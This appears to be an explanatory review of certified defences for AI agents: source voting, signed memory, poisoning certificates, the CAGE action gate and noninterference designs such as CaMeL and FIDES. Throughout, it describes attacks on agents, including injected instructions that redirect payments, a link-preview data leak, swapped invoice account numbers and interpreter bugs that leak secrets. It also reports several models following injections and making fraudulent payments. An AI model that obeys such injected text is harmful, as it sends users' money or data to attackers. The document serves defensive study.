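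In their argument about prompt injection, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also compare two situations that look identical to the agent. Here the system can avoid the error by passing the decision to a person. The theorem also shows that any other safe rule, given the same evidence and the same k, must abstain whenever this one does.

The condition becomes simple when N independent domains each report one value. A value is feasible if at most k of them disagree with it. All the honest domains report the truth, so a false value has at most k votes in favour and at least N − k against. No false value is feasible if N − k is greater than k, which means

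N > 2k.

Three domains are therefore enough if one may be dishonest, and five if two may be. If one domain controls several votes, this formula must use the largest number of votes that k domains can change in place of k.

When the condition fails, the system may still avoid a wrong action. With two domains, one of them possibly dishonest, the system can act if they agree, since at least one is honest. If they disagree, it has to abstain. Pandey and colleagues call this safety with abstention. The stronger guarantee, which they call exact-value tolerance, is that the system still finds the right value under attack. A rule that requires unanimity never certifies a false value as long as one domain is honest, but it lets a single corrupted source make the system abstain on every bill.

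Looking at several parts of an action together can settle a disagreement between sources. Suppose at most one domain is dishonest, and sources A and B name different payees. That alone doesn't show which payee is right. But if A also gives an amount that both C and D contradict, A must be dishonest and B's payee is right. Pandey and colleagues' system decides each part separately, so it would abstain here. This is still safe, but it sends more cases to a person than the theorem requires.

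### Which rule decides each part of a bill

The bill-paying agent must decide the payee, the amount and the account. Trusted software first sets the type of action, the transaction, which sources count as evidence and the highest permitted amount, based on the user's request and before the agent reads any outside document. Otherwise a poisoned document could steer the agent to a different transaction whose evidence is all valid.

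Suppose the user has ordered paper for up to £1,000, and the supplier's bill arrives. Several sources can name the payee, including the order, the bill and the bank. The system pays only if all the required sources agree or, when there are enough sources, if only one name is feasible.

The system can't choose the amount by a vote among the sources, because the order gives a ceiling and the bill gives the sum due. It therefore checks that the sum is no more than the ceiling plus a fixed tolerance. A supplier could still overcharge up to that limit, so the check caps the user's loss but doesn't prove that the bill is right.

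The account number is the field that matters most to a thief, but it usually appears only on the bill. With one source and one possible attacker, every account number is feasible, so no safe rule can choose one from the evidence. A trust label on the bill would record where the number came from, but not whether it is correct. The system needs a trusted anchor, a reference that the attacker can't change. Instead of counting sources, Pandey and colleagues protect the account number with a list made when the company approved the supplier. The system abstains unless the account is on this list and matches the payee's name at the bank.

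In simulations with one dishonest source, the full system blocked every attack, but removing any one of its checks let a corresponding type of attack succeed every time. Without the fixed transaction, an attacker could use an amount from another order. Without the approved list, money could go to an accomplice's account under a matching name. Without mandatory sources, a decision could rest on a single document.

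### How often independent sources exist

To see how often facts have enough independent sources, Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists. They counted the authorities behind each listing, first treating every list as independent and then merging lists from the same jurisdiction or organisation.

| Authorities behind a listing | Every list counted separately | Related lists merged |
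|---|---|---|
| One | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| Two or more | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Three or more | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Four or more | 14.5% | 11.7% |

After merging, about 15% of the entities had the three domains needed to recover the right value when one is corrupted, and about three quarters had only one domain. The true number of independent sources is probably lower, since authorities also share data and coordinate their decisions. Business payments may have more or fewer sources, so the figures don't show how many bills an agent could pay.

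Pandey and colleagues found a similar result for software packages, the pieces of reusable code that programmers download from public registries. An attacker may try to replace a package with a malicious version, so they checked 450 packages in the npm registry for evidence of which source-code repository each came from. About 16% seemed to have three witnesses: the registry entry, a signed record of how the package was built, and a statement in the repository itself. But GitHub had produced all the build records and also hosted the repositories, so an attacker who compromised a repository could forge both the build record and the statement. No package had three independent witnesses, and about 90% of the well-documented ones had exactly two. In another registry, PyPI, 32% of 300 packages seemed to have three witnesses, but again none had three independent ones.

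In a simulated attack on the npm registry, two witnesses, the registry and the repository, were enough to stop false information. The system certified no malicious source because the repository contradicted the registry wherever both had evidence. But it could not identify the right source when the two disagreed, so it had to abstain.

Tests of agents often provide even fewer sources for each fact. AgentDojo, which includes the bill-paying task, provides only one, so a rule that depends on agreement between sources would always abstain. Counting sources also doesn't help with errors inside a single structured result, such as a table whose rows all come from one database.

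### Five models and one shared reader

Pandey and colleagues also tested the system with five language models, on 80 simulated payments each. Every payment had five source documents. In 54 of the payments, one document contained an injected instruction meant to change the payee, account or amount. The model read each document separately, and the system then voted on the values.

Claude Opus 4.8 ignored all the injected instructions. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed every one when they read the corrupted document alone. When these four models read all five documents together and chose the payment themselves, they made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks. The voting system made no fraudulent payments with any model, and it usually made the correct payment despite the attack. On the 26 payments without an attack, it abstained once with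 Claude Opus 4.8 and never with the others.

The attacks were not adapted to the system, but this matters less than in most tests of defences because the proof holds even if the model obeys everything in the corrupted document. Better wording would therefore gain the attacker no more than that document's vote. The use of five independent documents is a bigger concern, since most of the real facts that Pandey and colleagues examined had only one or two sources.

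The guarantee also depends on four assumptions. Attackers must be unable to forge documents from domains they do not control. They must also be unable to tamper with the approved list or the bank's register of names. The identifier that links each document to its transaction must be reliable, and the model must correctly read the values in honest documents.

The last assumption is the hardest to justify, because the same model reads every document and one fault could affect all the votes. Pandey and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated payments, using each of the five models alone and then a different model for each document. Two honest documents never yielded the same wrong value in any set-up, which suggests that the true rate of such matching errors is below 2% per set-up. This statistical bound applies to accidental errors on one set of documents, and would not cover a model whose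 provider had secretly trained it to misread a particular supplier's name.

The system abstained unnecessarily on 4% of the payments because Claude Haiku 4.5 misread honest sources. One supplier's name contained Cyrillic letters, which the model converted to Latin letters in some documents but not in others, so the sources appeared to disagree.

### Memory that users can write to

Some agents store notes from earlier sessions to consult later. A user who tells such an agent something false can therefore affect its answers to other users. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combines two defences against corrupted notes. In one, a server signs every note that the agent writes, so that the system can ignore notes inserted directly into the database. In tests, this stopped all such insertions. It does not stop a legitimate user from giving the agent false information, because the agent's notes from that user's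 sessions have valid signatures.

To limit what such a user can do, the system retrieves 20 notes and answers the question five times, each time from five notes drawn at random. A judging model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If one of the 20 notes is false, each draw includes it with probability 1/4. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is

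10 × (1/4)³ × (3/4)² + 5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.104.

Sharma gives this as the certified limit on the attacker's success. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. The limit rises to 40% for two false notes and 68% for three.

This is much weaker than a proof that the answer can't change, since an attacker with one false note may still succeed about one time in ten. The calculation also leaves out ties. Two malicious answers, two correct ones and one labelled neither produce a tie, which the published rule does not prevent the malicious answer from winning. If every such tie went to the attacker, the limit would be 37%, the chance that at least two draws include the false note. The judge is also a problem, because a model that could reliably recognise malicious answers could block them. The certificate counts notes instead of users, so it needs some other limit on how many notes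 one person can add. Sharma suggests quotas and checks for near-duplicates.

### Poisoned training data

Voting can also protect against corrupted training examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) divides the training data into separate groups and trains one model on each. The models vote on every token of the output. Each example belongs to one group, so an attacker who changes k examples can affect the votes of at most k models.

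A certificate can guarantee stability, meaning that the attacker can't change the output at all, or validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on an agent's next step. Twelve choose to read the bill, seven to search the files, one to ask the user, and none to transfer money. An attacker who corrupts three models can make "search" win by ten votes to nine. To make "transfer" win, the attacker must corrupt seven, six that chose "read" and one that chose "search", which leaves those two options with six votes each. Validity can therefore hold against a much larger attack than stability can. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many models an attacker must corrupt to produce a particular harmful output.

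The method was tested on an agent that chooses among 150 tools, using 50,000 training examples split into 500 groups. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to get a different valid tool call. The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. The certificate covers wrong choices as well as right ones, so it doesn't show that the chosen tool is correct. Running all 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds, while the original model took 0.3 seconds.

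Guarantees for longer text cover only a short part of it. When 20 models were trained on examples of preferred replies and one example was changed, the basic method certified about six tokens as stable on average. The validity horizon, which measures how much of a given harmful reply the certificate covers, averaged 20 to 25 tokens. With nine changed examples, the averages fell to half a token or less for stability and eight or nine tokens for validity.

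The certificates cover only the harmful wording that the defender has specified, so the same advice in other words may get through. They also cover only the data used in this last stage of training. All the voting models start from the same base model, so an attacker who had poisoned that model's original training data could influence every vote.

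## Certificates over structured tool outputs

Agreement between sources can't protect an agent that has only one tool, and agents tend to accept what a tool returns. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the outputs of three kinds of tool without adding any instructions, so a filter for injected instructions would find nothing to flag. In one test, 14 models did arithmetic with a program whose results were wrong by a factor of up to two, sometimes with the sign reversed. Even on problems they could solve without the program, the models gave its wrong number as their answer 33.5% of the time on average. With altered web searches the figure was 56.4%, and for four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, it was between 33% and 40%.

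### What typed fields make possible

Many tools can return a record with named fields instead of free text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool declare the type of each field. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the tool's server to keep to the declared types and recommends that the software receiving the record check them. In the specification's weather example, temperature and humidity are numbers, but "conditions" is an ordinary string, so it could hold an injected instruction instead of a value like "Partly cloudy".

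Stricter types keep injected commands out of tool outputs. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) points out that numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list cannot contain a command written by the attacker. However, its threat model excludes false values, such as an account balance that is wrong but still a valid number.

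Typed records make false values easier to reason about. A record often has only a few category fields with a few possible values each, so a program can list the alternatives. A certificate can cover changes to the record's numbers up to a stated distance, as image certificates do for pixel values. The rule for acting on the record may also already exist as code, in which case the proof needs no oracle.

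*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) gave the first certificates that cover changes to categories and numbers together. Its models add up many simple tests, each on a single field. On a credit dataset with seven category fields, allowing one category to change lowered certified accuracy much more than allowing a small numerical drift. Accuracy averaged over the two classes was 74.1%, and the certified figure was 70.3% for the numerical drift, 52.7% for one changed category and 47.7% for both.

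### Checking every record that might be the true one

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's actions. CAGE is a gate, which allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. It checks whether the policy would permit the action for every record that might be the true one, whereas an ordinary gate checks only the record as received.

Let s be the record's categories and x its numbers. The perturbation set, which Delattre and colleagues call a neighbourhood, is

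B(s, x) = { (s′, x′) : s′ differs from s by at most d category changes, and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

The category changes are mix-ups that the operator considers plausible, such as an outdated source label or the wrong set of rules. Most of the experiments use d = 1 and ε = 0.10, with quantities such as risk scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. CAGE lists every allowed combination of categories and tries to prove, for each one, that the action is safe for all numbers within ε. If it can't prove this for every combination, it passes the decision to a person. Allowing one change gave 8 to 18 combinations in the experiments, and allowing three gave up to 256.

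### Why two separate proofs are not enough

Delattre and colleagues show that a simpler method can approve an unsafe action. That method allows an action if one proof shows it is safe when the categories change and a separate proof shows it is safe when the numbers drift.

In the paper's example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record labels the score as coming from a credit check, for which the policy allows scores up to 0.60. But the label may be out of date, and the score may come from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52. The score may also have drifted by up to 0.10.

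| What changes | Highest possible score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Score only | 0.56 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Source label only | 0.46 | 0.52 | Safe |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Unsafe |

The general proof takes a loose limit q and a strict limit q − Δ, where Δ is greater than zero. For a score x:

- drift alone is safe if x ≤ q − ε;
- a changed label alone is safe if x ≤ q − Δ;
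- both together can be unsafe if x > q − Δ − ε.

All three conditions hold when x is greater than q − Δ − ε and at most the smaller of q − ε and q − Δ. This interval has positive length, min(Δ, ε), so some scores always pass both separate proofs but fail the joint one. In the example, these scores run from just above 0.42 to 0.50.

The theorem is elementary, but a developer could easily make the mistake it describes. The theorem depends on the label changing what the number means. If both sources had the same limit, Δ would be zero and the gap would disappear. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports a related pattern in tests of agents and concludes that robustness to a mixture of faults does not follow from robustness to the worse fault alone.

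To close the gap, CAGE has to allow for a wrong source label. It then approves only scores up to 0.42, because 0.42 plus the drift reaches the strict limit. Every transaction from a genuine credit check with a score between 0.42 and 0.60 goes to a person, although the policy permits it. A better algorithm couldn't avoid this, because the neighbourhood of each such record contains an unsafe record, and any gate that is sound for that neighbourhood has to refuse the transaction.

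### Three levels of assurance

The strongest version, CAGE-Exact, proves something about the policy itself. It requires a policy written as code in which every limit applies to a weighted sum of the numbers, w·x ≤ b. The sum grows fastest in the direction of w, so the worst drift of length ε adds ε‖w‖. The action is safe for all allowed drifts exactly when

w·x + ε‖w‖ ≤ b

for every limit and every combination of categories. Delattre and colleagues compared their program with Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, on 200,000 records and found no disagreements. What remains unproved is whether the policy is a sensible one.

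Where nobody has written the policy down, CAGE-Lip uses a neural network trained on records labelled safe or unsafe. The network gives each action a score h, and a positive score means "allow". Its design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning that h can't change by more than the distance the numbers move. Therefore

h(s′, x′) ≥ h(s′, x) − ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ h(s′, x) − ε.

If h is above ε for every combination of categories, it stays positive throughout the neighbourhood. This proves that the network's decision stays "allow", but not that the decision is correct. In one test on card payments, 8.2% of CAGE-Lip's approvals were for actions that the policy forbade somewhere in the neighbourhood.

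CAGE-RS works with any gate, including one whose internals nobody can inspect. It lists the categories as before and applies randomized smoothing to the numbers, using 2,000 noisy copies for each combination of categories in most tests. The gate must be guaranteed to return "safe" on at least 90% of copies after the worst drift. When σ and ε are both 0.10, the Gaussian formula requires about 98.9% before the drift. The certificate again applies to the smoothed gate, not the policy. Sampling also adds a small chance of error, which builds up over repeated decisions.

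A test with real fraud labels shows how much the unproved part can matter. No one can write a rule in code that decides whether a payment is fraudulent, and the underlying network detected fraud only moderately well. CAGE-Lip certified 72% of the legitimate payments, but under attack it also let through 41% of the fraudulent ones, compared with about 48% for a similar gate without a certificate. CAGE-RS certified only 40% of the legitimate payments and let through 4.4% of the fraud. Approving fewer payments does not by itself explain this lower figure, because an ordinary gate set to approve the same share of all payments, 37%, let through 53% of the fraud.

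### False approvals and decisions left to people

To count the mistakes that CAGE prevents, Delattre and colleagues took 6,032 card-payment records that were safe as received but unsafe somewhere in the neighbourhood. A gate that applies the policy to the record as received approves them all by definition. A language model acting as judge approved 92%. When they described the neighbourhood to it and asked for the worst case, it approved 44% on average, with a range from none to all depending on the wording of the instruction. CAGE-Exact and CAGE-RS approved none, and CAGE-Lip approved 1.5%.

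They also ran 100 cases of the joint kind through Marble, an engine for screening transactions for fraud and money laundering, using a rule written for the test. The engine recorded all 100 unsafe approvals without CAGE and none with it. With CAGE, all 100 safe transactions in a comparison group still went through.

In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew the policy, the gate and the neighbourhood, and searched the neighbourhood for the most damaging change. Ordinary learned gates wrongly approved between 1.7% and 15% of cases in three simulated settings, and 47.5% in another test where the policy's threshold differed from the one used in training. The certified gates wrongly approved none. The theorem guarantees this for CAGE-Exact, so testing it can only reveal a programming error. For the certified gates that were learned, the zero is a measured result, and some of the samples were tiny.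 With one European payment rule, it is based on eight approvals, so the true rate could be as high as 32% at 95% confidence.

An attacker can still stop the system from working. The simulated attacker raised the share of decisions sent to a person from 41% to 99% by choosing inputs close to the limits. A cap on requests from each source lowered that share to 37%, but the system then discarded 84% of the attacker's requests, and an attacker with many identities might get around the cap.

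Even without an attack, people would still have a lot to do. The table shows results on ordinary traffic.

| Setting | Method | Unsafe only if categories and numbers both change | Approved without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | CAGE-Exact | 3.3% | 56.8% |
| Server monitoring | CAGE-Exact | 10.9% | 46.1% |
| Simulated policies written as code | CAGE-Lip | 12.0% | 12.3–13.6% |
| Payment and money-laundering rules | CAGE-RS | 6.5–9.8% | 2.0–9.2% |

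CAGE-Exact approves every action that is safe throughout the neighbourhood, so no sound gate could approve more than 56.8% of the card payments under the same policy and neighbourhood. Some of the remaining payments were unsafe anyway. The learned versions leave so many decisions to people that they seem practical only where a wrong approval is very expensive. CAGE-Exact is also the fastest, taking less than a microsecond to check a simple limit. The others take between 7 and 132 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the roughly 2.5 seconds a language model needs to write its response.

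### How much tampering the certificate covers

CAGE covers mix-ups and small errors well, but little of what an attacker could do with control of a tool. Delattre and colleagues chose the neighbourhood by injecting faults into the software that assembles records. Wrong source labels, wrong rule sets and labels that changed between reading and acting each altered one category and left the numbers unchanged. Of the numerical errors that passed the usual validity checks, 95% were below 0.10. Values placed in the wrong field and a cache that returned somebody else's record usually changed the numbers much more, so other software has to catch those faults.

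Age alone can take a record outside the neighbourhood. For repeated payments on the same card, the drift at the 95th percentile passed 0.10 after about ten seconds. With data about a minute old, wrong approvals made up 1.8% in one test and 3% to 5% in another. With data 120 days old, they reached 7.1%. The certificate was still correct for the neighbourhood, but the true record had moved outside it. Delattre and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing scores when each decision is made.

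The certificate does not cover fabricated records. In the researchers' tests, the gate approved 28% of fabricated scores that differed from the truth by 0.40, and all of those at the largest difference tested. A compromised tool can return any number, and the proof assumes that signatures and freshness checks have already ruled this out. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another defence for agents, likewise assumes that nobody alters content between the tool and the agent.

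Suppose the bill-paying agent's policy allows larger payments to established suppliers than to new ones. CAGE could protect against a wrong supplier label combined with a slightly outdated exchange rate, but not against a thief who swaps the account number. Changing one digit gives a different account, so small drift has no meaning for account numbers. There are also too many accounts to list as plausible mix-ups. If the neighbourhood did include every account, some would be off the user's approved list and the agent would never pay anyone. Catching a swapped number still requires checking it directly against that list or a second source.

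Free text that arrives with the record can't change the gate's decision about a given action, because the gate never reads it. But the language model reads it, and this can change which action the model proposes. In one test, injected text raised the share of proposals for high-risk actions from 85% to 100%. The gate blocked the unsafe ones, but it would allow an action that the policy permits even if the user never wanted it. When attacks on tool descriptions led the agent to choose a different type of action, the rate of unsafe actions was still 31% with the gate in place.

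Faulty data can have the same effect even if it contains no instructions. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026), one kind of faulty response changed the agent's most likely next action in 15 cases. Nine of the new actions would have written or changed data, and none would have checked the response.

It is also unclear how often real agents face the problem that CAGE solves. Delattre and colleagues scanned 5,002 tools in public MCP registries and found 622 with typed returns. Of these, 31 seemed to have a numerical limit that might depend on the data's source, but none had documentation of such a rule. The nearest real example was a French housing scheme whose income ceiling varies by zone. An ordinary gate approved all 1,773 applications that were unsafe only under a joint change, while CAGE-Exact approved none. However, the zone is a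 fact about the application, not a label recording which tool supplied the data.

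## Guarantees from keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CAGE checks an action after a language model has proposed it, so text in a tool return can still influence what the model proposes. A stronger guarantee is possible if the component that chooses the actions never reads that text. The proof is then about the software around the model, which controls what each component can read and do. This proof holds even if an injection completely compromises the model that reads it.

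### The same actions whatever the text

Computer scientists call this property noninterference, a term that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. For a user's request r, let A(r, u) be the protected actions that the system takes when the untrusted text is u. Noninterference requires

A(r, u) = A(r, u′) for every request r and all texts u and u′.

The perturbation set therefore contains everything an attacker could write, at any length and in any language. The proof doesn't require a distance measure, because it doesn't matter how far u′ is from u. It also doesn't require an oracle to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing or whether either is harmful, because a program only has to compare two lists of actions.

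In the simplest case the proof takes one line, because a function that never receives u can't depend on u. But useful agents have to handle untrusted text somewhere, so the software must track where it goes. It labels every value as trusted or untrusted, and labels anything computed from an untrusted value as untrusted. Changing the untrusted inputs must then never change a value labelled trusted.

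*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves this for every program in a small programming language for agents, with a proof checked in Lean. Because language models answer partly at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes. Its one exception is that untrusted text may affect whether a run finishes, for example by triggering a block.

The proof compares each real run with an imaginary one that skips every step depending on untrusted data and puts an empty value in its place. Two versions of the untrusted text give the same imaginary run. Let ω(q) be the probability that this run ends in the trusted outcome q, and let μ₁(q) and μ₂(q) be the probabilities for the two real runs. Skipping steps can only make a run more likely to finish, so

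μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₂(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

The values of ω(q) sum to at most 1, so the two real runs can differ only through the probability lost to unfinished runs. If 10% of runs fail to finish with one text and 20% with the other, the two distributions are at most 15 percentage points apart. If every run finishes, the two distributions are identical.

### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models, an idea it takes from the programmer Simon Willison. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a small task: find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program, roughly like this:

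```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The second line calls the quarantined model, which reads the untrusted messages but has no tools. Someone might have posted a message in the channel with an instruction to send the user's files to an outsider. Even if that message deceives the quarantined model, the model can only return a value, which the interpreter stores as "address". The program has no step that sends files, and the privileged model, which could have written one, never sees the message.

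The attacker can still change the value, for example by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and those records, and allows or denies the call. In this example, the words "Meeting at 3pm" come from the user, but the address comes from the channel, so a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients denies the call.

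The policy also denies the call when the address really is Bob's, so the task fails or waits for the user's approval. A looser policy would complete the task but would also let the attacker redirect the message. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs, which finds the conflict before the agent has called any tool. The privileged model can then try to write a program that complies.

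### Letting the planner read a little

CaMeL's privileged model can't revise its program after seeing what a tool returned. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model work one step at a time. FIDES puts untrusted text into a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to other tools without reading the text. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then marks the whole conversation as untrusted, and the main policy blocks any consequential action chosen after that.

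Another policy protects secrets by giving each item a list of permitted readers. Text made from two items may go only to people on both lists. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cai may read one report and Ben, Cai and Dee may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Cai.

FIDES can also let the planner read a very short answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner can ask an isolated model whose output the software restricts to yes or no. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can flip the answer, but a one-bit answer can't carry an instruction. A choice among eight options carries at most three bits. The operator still has to decide which actions are harmless enough to let an attacker trigger them this way.

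Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Secret data can't flow directly into anything an outsider can see, but the agent's choice of tools may still reveal information. If an agent emails the accountant only when the balance is above £10,000, the accountant learns something about the balance without seeing the figure. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read a secret.

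### Narrower agents and rules for whole runs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

- The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results, so no tool return can affect it.
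- The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything. If the task is to send today's schedule to the user's boss, an injection in the calendar can change the text of the email but not add another email.
- A separate model reads each document and may return only something harmless, such as yes or no. A malicious file can get itself counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent send other files.
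- A privileged model plans while a quarantined model reads.
- The privileged model writes a full program, as in CaMeL.
- The software deletes the user's own words before the model writes its reply, which protects a sales chatbot from a customer who tries to talk it into a discount.

The paper's main contribution is showing how well simple methods can protect a narrow agent. For example, a customer-service bot that can choose from only three actions doesn't need labels or an interpreter.

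Invariant Labs' analyser checks an agent's trace, the list of messages, tool calls and tool outputs so far, without changing the agent. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) describes a leak in which an agent summarises customer feedback from a spreadsheet and sends the summary to the user on Slack. An injected instruction gets the agent to include a link whose address contains data from the spreadsheet. Slack automatically opens the link to show a preview, which sends the data to the attacker's server. The attack worked on two widely used systems, whose providers have since fixed the vulnerability.

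The analyser can stop this leak with a rule that forbids Slack messages with link previews once the agent has read a document. The rule depends only on the order of events, so it works however the injected text is worded. The analyser guarantees that no run breaks a listed rule. This is weaker than noninterference, because injected text can still influence which permitted action the agent chooses. A rule that calls a classifier, for example to recognise personal data, is only as reliable as that classifier.

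### Task completion on AgentDojo

Agents with these guarantees complete fewer tasks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) gives CaMeL's headline result as 77% of AgentDojo's tasks completed, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with newer models, and also tested their own agent, Randori. The table shows completion rates without an attack, but the sources differ on whether CaMeL's headline figures include attacks. The FIDES figures are averages over the four groups of tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

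| System and model | Tasks | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, o3 | All 97 | 84% (undefended agent) | 77% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | All 97 | 82% (undefended agent) | 52% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 16 banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 16 banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 16 banking | not tested | 75.0% |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 16 banking | not tested | 64.6% |

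The drop for CaMeL is much larger in banking than overall, probably because the right actions in banking tasks more often depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues found that this was true of 44% of banking tasks but only 5% of office tasks. The banking figures are also rough, with margins of about 19 to 27 percentage points either way, because there are so few tasks.

In return, the checks stop the attacks. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none with them. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring reported three against the full system, which they judged to be scoring errors.)

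Much of the protection comes from planning the tool calls before reading untrusted text. Garby and colleagues paired each banking task with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would not normally contain. In the other 47, the program already contains a suitable call, and only a policy can stop the attack. The 97 include one exception. When the task was to follow the instructions in a file, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that carried out whichever tool call the file named. With the policies off, this let the attacker choose any tool.

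Randori completes more tasks because its planner can endorse data, which means marking a particular untrusted value as trusted in the program it writes. The planner must do this before it sees any real data. Without endorsement, the completion rate fell from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5 and from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus. With endorsement, two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs.

The designs also use more computation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer. Its CaMeL-style agent added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, and its FIDES-style agent, which resends the whole history to the planner at every step, added 29.6 times.

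### A correct program that pays a thief

Both successful attacks on Randori replaced the contents of a file that the user had asked the agent to pay from. The bill-paying agent could fail in the same way. For "bill-december-2023.txt", a privileged model might write:

```
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
account, amount = quarantined_model("Find the account and the sum due", bill)
send_money(account, amount)
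```

This program reads the right file, makes one payment and does nothing the user didn't ask for. But if a thief has replaced the account number on the invoice with their own, the quarantined model copies that number accurately and the program pays the thief.

Whether this violates noninterference depends on what the system protects. If it protects only the list of tool calls, the guarantee holds even though the money is lost, because the list is the same for both invoices. If it also protects the account number, the policy must block the payment for the genuine invoice too. Endorsing the number gives up that protection. CaMeL's designers encountered the same case in their tests and, according to Garby and colleagues, place it outside their threat model. The system still needs an approved list or an independent source to tell the two invoices apart.

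False text can also do harm by misleading the user. An injected sentence may make the quarantined model leave a complaint out of a summary or return an empty summary. No protected action changes, but the user may then give the agent a bad order, which it will treat as trusted. CaMeL explicitly does not address this problem.

For other tasks, the planner can't write a complete program until the agent has read something. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the planner can't determine in advance which tools it will need. It can write branches for the possibilities it predicts, and an attacker can then choose which of those branches runs but can't add a new one. If the list could contain anything, someone has to endorse the list or approve the actions. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

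### Labels, policies and trusted code

A noninterference proof takes the labels as given. These systems normally treat the user's words as trusted, so if a user pastes in text from a website, any attacker's words in it are also labeled trusted. Narisetty and colleagues add that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

The policy can also be wrong. Balunović and colleagues give an example rule meant to stop an agent that has read personal data in a document from emailing anyone except the document's owner. As printed, the rule raises an error when the recipient *is* the owner, so the analyser would block the permitted emails and allow the forbidden ones. This is probably a slip in a short example, but no proof about the analyser would reveal it.

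Bugs in the trusted code can break the guarantee. Garby and colleagues found several in CaMeL's interpreter, including one that leaks secrets through steps the program doesn't take. In a simplified version, a variable called "rich" starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when it changes. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and public. A later line can then send an email if the variable is "yes", which reveals that the balance is high.

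One such leak reveals a single bit. But CaMeL lets the privileged model retry after an error, and the retry loop runs outside the part of the software that tracks secrets. An attacker could use repeated attempts to extract a whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text made it trusted.

Garby and colleagues' own language rules out this class of error, because the Lean proof covers the interpreter that runs the agent. The proof still relies on the developer to label the data sources correctly and put checks on the dangerous tools. It also models outside tools as part of the program, and the paper lists the lack of a better model as a limitation.

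### Attackers who adapt

An attacker cannot defeat a correct noninterference proof by rewording the untrusted text, so an adaptive attacker has to look for bugs, wrong labels or components that still rely on a model's judgement. Narisetty and colleagues attacked a model-dependent component of Progent, a defence that checks every tool call against fixed-format rules. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them after reading what tools return.

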